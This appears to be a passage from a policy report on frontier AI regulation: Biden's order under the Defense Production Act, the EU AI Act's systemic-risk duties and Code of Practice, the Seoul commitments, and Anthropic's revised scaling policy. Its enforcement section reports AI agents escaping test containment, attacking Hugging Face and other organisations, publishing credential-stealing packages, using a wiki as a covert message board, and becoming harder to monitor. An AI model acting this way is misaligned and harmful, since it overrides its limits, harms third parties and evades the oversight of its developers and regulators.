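The table applies the five conditions for a binding obligation to the survey, the proposed rule and the testing agreements.

| Condition | Survey, January 2024 | Proposed rule, September 2024 | Testing agreements, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-holder | Companies Commerce identified as developing or planning the models | US companies and people above the thresholds | Anthropic and OpenAI |
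| Specific duty | Answer the questions | Notify each quarter and answer questions within 30 days | Give access to major new models |
| Authority | Commerce | Commerce | None that could compel access |
| Consequence | Criminal penalties under the Defense Production Act | The same | None announced |
| In force | Yes | Never | Yes, as a voluntary agreement |

Only the survey meets all five. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, confirms that the act provides criminal penalties for noncompliance. So within three months of the order, the US government had legally obliged frontier developers to do something, but only to answer questions. Commerce never finished the rule needed to impose the continuing duty that Biden had ordered.

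### Did Biden stretch the Defense Production Act?

Republicans objected to the legal basis from the start. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the act inconsistent and concerning (Axios, *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI*, 2023). She pointed out that he had not used the same powers to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production. In March 2024 a House subcommittee held a hearing on "White House Overreach on AI". The witnesses included a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (Chilson, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

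Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, set out a fuller legal case. Section 705 allows the president to collect information needed to administer the act, whose purpose is to secure goods and services for national defence. Presidents had mostly used the act to deal with shortages of physical goods, from minerals in the Cold War to ventilators in the pandemic, but AI was not in short supply. Mehra thought courts might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find a power of great economic or political significance in a statute that does not clearly grant it.

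Part of this argument is weak. To show that the reporting duties had little to do with defence, Mehra quotes passages about bias, jobs and the labelling of AI content, but these come from the order's opening statements of purpose and policy. Section 4.2 itself mentions bioweapons and software exploits, which relate much more clearly to defence. Mehra also accepts that a president could probably require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. The remaining, narrower disagreement is about how closely each question to a company must relate to a defence need.

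Commerce defended its use of the act in the proposed rule by arguing that makers of military equipment would need advanced models to stay competitive, so the government had to know whether the models were reliable and secure and who was building them. Its last reason was that enemies or terrorists might use the models to develop weapons. This danger, which leaders had stressed in 2023, came after military supply in the legal justification, probably because the act is mainly about supply.

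LawAI's memo supports the order's legality, with reservations. It calls two popular objections "legally dubious": that the act concerns production rather than restriction, and that AI is not a national emergency. But it notes that the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of defence-related industries, and that open-ended reporting in peacetime was unusual. President George H. W. Bush complained in 1992 that even peacetime surveys would "intrude inappropriately" on business owners and workers.

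On this evidence, the January survey was easier to defend than the quarterly system. Section 705 expressly covers studies of the industrial base, and Commerce had conducted them for decades. The statute also allows the government to "require such reports" without limiting them to one-off reports, so there was also a reasonable argument for the proposed quarterly rule. No court ruled on the question. LawAI knew of no lawsuit in July 2024, and the order was revoked six months later.

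The power to demand information was also mild compared with others in the act. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply its models on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth probably meant Title I, which lets the government force companies to accept contracts, and calls this far more coercive than the reporting that Republicans had criticised. He adds that Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the act does not cover AI at all.

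But a power to collect information could not have supported a duty to stop. In May 2026, a month before Trump signed a new executive order on AI, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that this power does not even let the government demand a model for testing before release. LawAI likewise concludes that a full system for licensing frontier models would need new legislation. Using an existing statute let Biden demand reports quickly but limited what he could demand.

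### The revocation and what survived

On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order by signing Executive Order 14148, which did not need a vote in Congress. CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, a copy of part of the US Code, records the revocation as item (ggg) in the long list of cancelled orders in section 2 of Trump's order.

Executive Order 14179 followed three days later. It directed officials to review immediately every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order, which it calls "the revoked Executive Order 14110" (Federal Register, 2025). The review was necessary because revoking an order does not automatically cancel the guidelines, agreements and other documents that agencies have produced under it. Executive Order 14179 also called for a new AI action plan.

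The revocation removed the basis for the reporting programme. Companies had already answered the January survey, so the main effect was to prevent the quarterly reporting that would have followed.

Voluntary testing continued. The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and Ball and Frazier reported in May 2026 that the leading developers were giving it their models to test. AGORA lists the National Security Memorandum, a separate document, as enacted and Biden's order as defunct. The listing is only modest evidence that agencies still follow the memorandum.

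## The EU's systemic-risk rules, from negotiation to enforcement

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, fine the developers of frontier models and make them take a model off the market. President Biden's order gave American officials neither of these powers. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 contained no duties for such models. It sorted AI systems by intended use and put most of the duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model has no single intended use, because it can perform many tasks and be built into many products.

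### How general-purpose models entered the bill

EU governments had begun discussing this gap before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their December 2022 negotiating position covered general-purpose systems but left the Commission to decide later how the high-risk rules would apply to them.

The European Parliament wanted to put the duties in the law itself. Its text of 14 June 2023 covered "foundation models", large models trained on broad data. It would have required developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, involve independent experts, and register their models in an EU database. The text had no compute threshold, so a start-up would have had the same duties as OpenAI.

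France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper in November 2023, arguing that the EU should regulate the uses of AI and not the models themselves. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", under which developers would publish basic information about each model and face no penalties at first. France and Germany each hoped a young domestic company, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, would compete with American companies.

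On 8 December, negotiators agreed on two levels of duty. Every GPAI developer would have to document its models and respect copyright. Developers of the most capable models would also have to assess and reduce "systemic risks" or face fines. A code of practice would set out the details. The three governments therefore got a code, but unlike Canada's, it was backed by a legal duty. The Act entered into force in August 2024.

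### What the warnings changed

Parliament's committees approved the relevant text on 11 May 2023, before the extinction statement and any of the five leaders' statements, so the leaders' warnings that year cannot explain why Parliament wanted rules for these models. ChatGPT is a better explanation. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the think tank Institute for Law & AI, dates the section on models to the months after ChatGPT's release. A legal commentary, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, also connects the section with the rapid spread of generative AI.

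A warning from outside government played some part. In April 2023 a group of members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act, including Parliament's two lead negotiators, replied publicly to the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They found some of the letter alarmist but agreed with its main message, and promised rules specifically for foundation models.

The governments' statements had a clearer effect on the list of dangers. EU laws open with recitals, paragraphs that explain the law and guide its interpretation but impose no duties. Recital 110 of the Act lists risks that "international approaches" had identified. One is "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that also appears in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed a month before the compromise. The recital also lists the risk of models copying themselves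 or training other models, in nearly the same words as the G7's code. Parliament's article on foundation models had mentioned neither loss of control nor CBRN weapons.

Von der Leyen had quoted the extinction statement when she urged legislators to adopt the Act. Her speech may have added to the pressure for a deal, but there is no direct evidence that it changed anyone's position.

### Which models the rules cover

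The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products that other firms build on a model. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, so the standard rises as models improve.

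That definition would be hard to apply to a model that nobody has built yet, so the law adds a presumption. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, unless the developer can show otherwise. This threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order, so a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have escaped the American reporting duty but falls under the European rules.

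The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that a training run at the systemic-risk threshold cost tens of millions of euros, and said that only a handful of companies then developed such models. Both figures reflect the technology of 2024.

The Commission can correct the threshold in two ways:

- It can designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the model's size, its test results and how many businesses use it.
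- It can change the threshold itself through a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless Parliament or the member governments object. It doesn't need a new law.

These powers partly address the objection that compute is a crude measure of danger. The Commission can apply the rules to a small but unusually capable model, though only after noticing it.

Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. Companies budget for computing power in advance, so they will often know before training starts. A developer can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, but the Commission decides whether to accept that argument.

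### The four duties

Developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with systemic risk have four duties under Article 55, in addition to the documentation and copyright duties that apply to every GPAI developer.

| Duty | Kind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing | Assess | Biologists try to get the model to help them make a pathogen |
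| Assess and mitigate systemic risks, including their sources | Assess and mitigate | The developer finds that the model helps too much and blocks such requests |
| Track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" | Disclose | The developer tells the Commission that its agent broke into another firm's servers |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately | Mitigate | The developer stops hackers and insiders from copying the model weights |

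The duty on security made a 2023 promise legally binding in the EU. Of the eight White House commitments, companies had scored lowest on protecting model weights, because few had published evidence that they were doing it. The Commission can require companies to give it that evidence privately.

None of the four is a duty to stop. That comes from the Commission's enforcement powers.

### What the Commission can do

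The Commission acts through its AI Office. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) sets out the four articles that give the Commission most of its powers over these developers.

1. **Information (Article 91).** It can ask for documents and answers.
2. **Access (Article 92).** It can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can ask for access to the model, including its source code.
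3. **Measures (Article 93).** It can tell a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
4. **Fines (Article 101).** It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In the EU, a restriction might limit a model to certain customers or switch off certain functions. A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers copies customers already have. A company that runs a model on its own servers could comply with a recall by switching off access. If the company had published the model's weights, thousands of people might hold copies that nobody could retrieve.

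Under the Act, the Commission may "request" these measures, and it can fine a developer that ignores the request, refuses access to a model, or gives false, incomplete or misleading information. Before requesting a measure, the Commission can open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding.

For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine would be 3% of turnover, or €900 million. For one with a turnover of €100 million, 3% would be €3 million, so the €15 million limit would apply instead. The 3% limit is the higher of the two when turnover exceeds €500 million.

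The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. They did not meet the test for a binding obligation during that year, because no authority could impose a consequence. Since 2 August 2026, they have met all five conditions for models placed on the EU market on or after 2 August 2025. Developers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply, as Wilson Sonsini explains. Specificity is the condition the duties meet least clearly, because Article 55 does not say how much testing or mitigation is enough.

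### The Code of Practice

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to fill in that detail. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Many developers of these models had already promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to write safety frameworks.

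Every signatory to the chapter must assess four risks. Three are the dangers that leaders had stressed most in 2023: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The fourth is harmful manipulation, in which a model distorts people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale, for example by deceiving them. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

A signatory then sorts the danger into risk tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. For biology, the lowest tier might cover a model that repeats textbook facts, a middle tier one that helps a trained scientist solve laboratory problems, and the top tier one that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The signatory must define at least one tier that its model has not yet reached and explain how it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin for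 errors in its tests.

The signatory promises to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards, delaying the release or withdrawing the model. This promise is stronger than anything in the White House commitments, but the signatory still decides what counts as acceptable.

Two documents record these decisions. A safety and security framework describes the company's general method. A model report explains how the company applied that method to one model, and includes the test results, safeguards and reasons for releasing it. The company sends both to the AI Office, and outsiders see at most a summary.

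The company must also decide who is responsible for managing the risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles. Roughly, oversight means supervising the company's handling of a risk, ownership means managing it from day to day, support and monitoring means helping and monitoring the people who manage it, and assurance means checking independently whether the system works. The company must give the people in these roles enough money, staff, information and computing power.

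The Code also sets specific deadlines for the requirement to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was directly or indirectly involved.

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or self-copying of a model's weights | 5 days |
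| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

### Who signed and what refusal changes

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code, according to the list the Commission published in August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer appeared on the list. By mid-2026, the Commission said that "most of the relevant providers" had signed and were carrying out the Code.

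A developer that refuses to sign the Code still has all four duties. Article 55, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, requires it to show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. In practice, it has to design its own method and persuade officials that the method is good enough. A signatory can point to the Code. LawAI notes that the Commission has promised signatories "increased trust" and will focus on whether they keep to the Code. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

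Breaking the Code is not itself an offence. If a signatory submitted its model report a month late, the Commission would still have to show that the company had breached the Act, and the missed deadline would be evidence of that.

### One model from planning to release

Suppose a company that has signed the Code plans to train its first large model, with 400 billion parameters, on 30 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training will take 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations, about seven times the threshold.

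1. **11 January 2027.** Managers approve the training run. The company now knows that the model will exceed the threshold and has until 25 January to notify the Commission.
2. **22 February.** If it notified the Commission on the last possible day, it has four weeks to adopt its safety framework. It then has five working days to give the AI Office a copy.
3. **Spring.** Training begins. The company runs lighter tests at points it chose in advance, for instance whenever the amount of computation doubles.
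4. **Summer.** Full tests show that the model can guide a novice through several difficult steps in making a pathogen, which puts it in the top biological tier. The company adds filters and trains the model to refuse. Outside evaluators then try to get past these safeguards.
5. **Late August.** The evaluators fail, and the company judges the remaining risk acceptable. If they had succeeded, the Code would have required it to improve the safeguards or hold the model back.
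6. **1 September.** The company releases the model in the EU and sends the AI Office its model report. If it had good reason for a delay, it could send an interim report that day and the full one by 22 September.
7. **4 October.** The company learns that someone used the model to cause serious and irreversible damage to a power network. Its first report is due by 6 October.

No official has to approve the model at any point, so if the AI Office does nothing, the company can release it on its own judgement. The Commission can ask questions once the company has notified it, and could test the model and restrict it if it found serious grounds for concern.

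### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office prefers to hold "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discuss a company's practices and ask for improvements, before it uses its formal powers. The European Commission said in its guidance on the August 2026 change that these talks would continue and perhaps intensify, with formal powers reserved for cases where talks were not enough.

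The AI Office had more than 140 employees before its powers took effect, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* takes these figures from an answer to Parliament by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts assists the office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office also opened a channel through which employees of AI companies can report violations confidentially.

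The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how developers kept people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model after release. More than 30 companies received separate requests about copyright.

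Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said the Commission was already in close contact with some developers, so it had not written to all of them. Euractiv adds that a company that ignored a first request would get a second before facing a fine for not answering.

OpenAI had already disclosed in July that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic had also said that its Claude model reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

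OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirmed the requests in November. The office had asked about every case in which a model broke out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

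As of 6 December 2026, the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and had not opened formal proceedings or fined any developer under these rules. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or January.

### Whether the rules cover a model under test

Both companies' incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers therefore think the escapes fall outside the law. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the cases a test of whether the Act covers rogue models that escape.

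OpenAI used two models in the tests, an internal one that it did not intend to release and GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released on 9 July while the incident was under way. About 1,200 agents took part, and some 700 of them joined the attack. LawAI argues that Sol's release probably brought the whole incident within the Act, including the internal model's part in it. It also cites legal scholars who think that a model meant for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, even if enforcement has to wait until its launch.

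The structure of the law supports that last argument. A company must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will exceed the threshold, which may be months before release. Article 55 also requires adversarial testing, and it would be odd if the regulator had no interest in a dangerous failure in those tests. But these arguments are weaker for a model that a company never intends to sell. A developer could keep its most capable model for internal research, where a loss of control might begin, and it is unclear how far the law would apply.

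A second problem is that legislators wrote the definition of a "serious incident" for AI systems with a particular use, such as a medical tool, and did not adapt it when they added the rules on models. It covers death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The attack on Hugging Face caused no physical damage, and Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure, so on a literal reading OpenAI may not have had to report the attack.

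The Commission has tried to close this gap through interpretation. Its guidelines of 18 July 2025 (DLA Piper, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025) treat a serious cybersecurity breach as a serious incident, as does the Code, but neither text binds a court. LawAI finds the Commission's reading persuasive because regulators need to know about such breaches to do their job, but it wants the guidelines to confirm that they cover attacks by a model as well as attacks on one.

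OpenAI's behaviour so far shows why the wording matters. The company reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. It also reported that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, though Regnier would not say when that report arrived. But it did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. If the duty to report were clear, the AI Office would not have to learn of such events from outside researchers.

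### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, a law meant to simplify its digital rules. The amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, most of which would have applied from 2 August 2026. These duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems with sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Omnibus also added a ban on nudification apps.

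It left the systemic-risk duties and their enforcement date alone. As a result, rules on hiring software, which the Commission proposed in 2021, will apply more than two years after the rules on frontier models, which legislators added late in the negotiations. The frontier rules had some practical advantages, since they were already in effect and covered few companies, and the Code was ready, while the technical standards for high-risk systems were late.

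### Criticisms and replies

Some critics think the rules trust companies too much. According to Uuk, three civil society groups, joined by two members of Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders in November 2026 that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about their computing power and test results. In *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt similarly argue that the discretion given to developers could weaken the limits on agents, and that governments struggle to pay for the expertise they need.

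Defenders can reply that self-assessment is only the first step. The Code generally requires signatories to bring in independent evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. The Commission can also test models itself and fine a company that misleads it. Under the promises of 2023, by contrast, nobody could demand evidence. But the power to test models is worth little without people able to use it, so the critics have the stronger argument until the EU has more capacity to evaluate AI. The EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September and was testing both. Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, said that the EU would expand its evaluation capacity and aimed to have it operational by 2027.

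A related complaint is that the rules don't set an acceptable level of risk. Two companies could get the same test results, follow their own frameworks, and reach opposite decisions. The usual defence is that nobody yet knows how to turn a score on a biology test into a probability of mass death, so any fixed limit would be arbitrary and soon out of date. That is a good reason to keep a number out of the law, but a weaker reason to leave the judgement to the company that profits from the release. The AI Office will see every signatory's framework and could use the most cautious ones as a standard for the rest. The Act does not prevent the Commission from asking a company with looser criteria to justify them.

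Gardhouse and colleagues also question whether rules built around a model can control agents. The Act largely assumes that a product's risks stay fairly stable after release, but an agent's risks depend on the tools and accounts its users give it. The Code partly addresses this by requiring companies to monitor their models after release and update their model reports regularly, at least every six months for their most capable models. But an agent can do a lot between updates, and the business that connects it to a bank account may not be the company that wrote the report.

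Companies have mostly complained about the burden. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties, including those on general-purpose models. They argued that complex and unclear rules would hold Europe back. The complaint is somewhat reasonable for small businesses using AI, and the Omnibus gave those with high-risk systems more time. It is less convincing for the systemic-risk duties, which apply to firms that can spend tens of millions of euros on a single training run. Mistral signed the Code within weeks of asking for the pause.

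## The Seoul commitments and the later summits

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, AI companies promised to write safety frameworks. South Korea and the UK hosted the summit as the successor to Bletchley. The EU's Code of Practice, published fourteen months later, now requires its signatories to write the same kind of framework. The companies also promised to hold back any model they could not make safe enough, which none of the White House commitments had required.

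Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Ten were North American: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), the only Chinese company. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI also joined on 7 February 2025.

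### What the companies promised

Each company undertook to do four things with its frontier models:

1. Assess the risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and check whether a model has crossed them.
3. Explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds.
4. Continue developing or deploying a model only if the remaining risk stays below them. "In the extreme", if no safeguard can achieve this, the company will not develop or deploy the model at all.

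Suppose a company decides that a model able to shut down a power grid by itself would be intolerable, and tests show that its new model can do this on a simulated grid. The company has promised not to release the model unless it can reliably stop customers from using that ability.

The weakness of the commitments is that each company sets its own thresholds. Companies are supposed to consult trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate", and to give specific examples of situations they would consider intolerable. But the text doesn't define "severe", so a company that sets a very high threshold might never have to stop.

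The promise to publish was easier to check. Every company had to release a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A company could change its approach later if it publicly explained why.

The companies also affirmed eight practices that match the White House commitments one for one. This extended those commitments to companies in France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China, but gave nobody the power to enforce them. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that journalists asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

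### What the governments promised

On the first day of the Seoul summit, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to a general declaration, which the Australian Government reproduced in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to a longer statement. Chinese officials took part in the discussions, but China did not sign the ministers' statement.

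The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is more precise about the dangers than the Bletchley Declaration. Ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped terrorists or other non-state groups to make or use chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of a model that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

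Ministers also planned to work with companies, researchers and campaign groups to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe. Government thresholds could have fixed the main weakness in the companies' promises by giving outsiders a common standard to hold them to. But ministers set out only an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* described this more strongly, as an agreement to "develop shared risk thresholds".

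The Paris summit produced no shared thresholds. Even the EU's Code leaves each signatory to choose its own risk tiers.

### How many companies published a framework

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, keeps a list of the published frameworks. Twelve of the twenty signatories had published one by March 2025, a month after the deadline (METR, 2025). Ten of the twelve were among the first sixteen signatories.

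Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so it did not prompt them. The other seven of the ten companies published theirs in the ten months after it, several within days of the Paris deadline. This timing is better evidence that a promise changed companies' behaviour than any available for the White House commitments. But the EU was drafting its Code during the same months, which gave companies another reason to write a framework.

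METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Mistral and Z.ai had still not published a framework by mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

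Publishing a document did not always mean including the promises made in Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve frameworks in December 2025:

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 |

Only six companies, fewer than a third of the signatories, had put all three of the central Seoul promises into their own policies: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

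### How reviewers rated the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, published the most detailed rating in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

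All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, and often did not say who would make the final decision. Seven scored zero on using internal auditors. Some measured their risk against their competitors', so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking a promise.

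Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this was a demanding test for a young industry. It also measured what companies had written rather than what they did. But a company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so most companies could have done much better by copying their competitors.

The Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, had seven outside experts grade nine companies in June 2026. For safety frameworks, they gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C-, xAI a D and Mistral an F. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

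### Anthropic changes its pause commitment

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then rules. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards, or pause if it could not do so in time.

The pledge always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. The second version broadened the exception in a footnote, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. Many readers nevertheless took the pledge as firm, and Anthropic did not correct them.

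The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped the general pledge. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter measures, including security good enough to stop most state-backed hackers from stealing a model, are now mostly recommendations to the industry. Anthropic wrote, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

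Anthropic gave several reasons:

- **Competition.** If a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. The careful company would also lose its ability to do useful safety research.
- **Unclear tests.** Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished.
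- **Politics.** Anthropic (2026) had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act. Instead, it found that they had moved slowly and that the political climate had turned against regulation.
- **Feasibility.** One company might be unable to meet the highest security standards without help from governments. The think tank RAND had described the strictest of them as "currently not possible".

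Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have contained the catastrophic risk and it has not yet matched them. The policy does not require Anthropic to delay when a close competitor has not contained the risk.

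That is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic signed in Seoul, where the promise to hold back a dangerous model made no exception for what competitors might do. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text lets signatories change their approach if they explain why, and that it gave a long explanation. But that passage covers how a company meets the commitments, and dropping the promise to stop goes further.

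In return, Anthropic promised to publish a report on the overall risk of its models every three to six months, and a "roadmap" of safety goals that it would grade itself on. The reports also cover some models that it uses only internally. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. In April it added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026), but this does not commit it to pausing.

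Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, were at first rather negative about Anthropic's new policy but became more positive. They thought it better to admit a constraint than to keep a promise the company would not follow. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could have triggered a costly pause. But they worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would copy the weaker pledge but not the new reports. They also noted that Anthropic still mostly judges its own progress.

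Chris Painter, METR's policy director, took the change as a sign that Anthropic thought it had to go into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes the remark from *TIME*.

The dispute depends largely on what would happen if one leading developer paused. A pause might achieve little if less careful rivals were close behind, but it could achieve a great deal if it alarmed governments enough to restrain every developer. Anthropic has now given up the commitment that might have prompted them to act. Its argument about competition is sound but incomplete, because it also supports regulation: a law could make all the competitors stop at once. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was not pushing for such rules as hard as its own reasoning implied it should.

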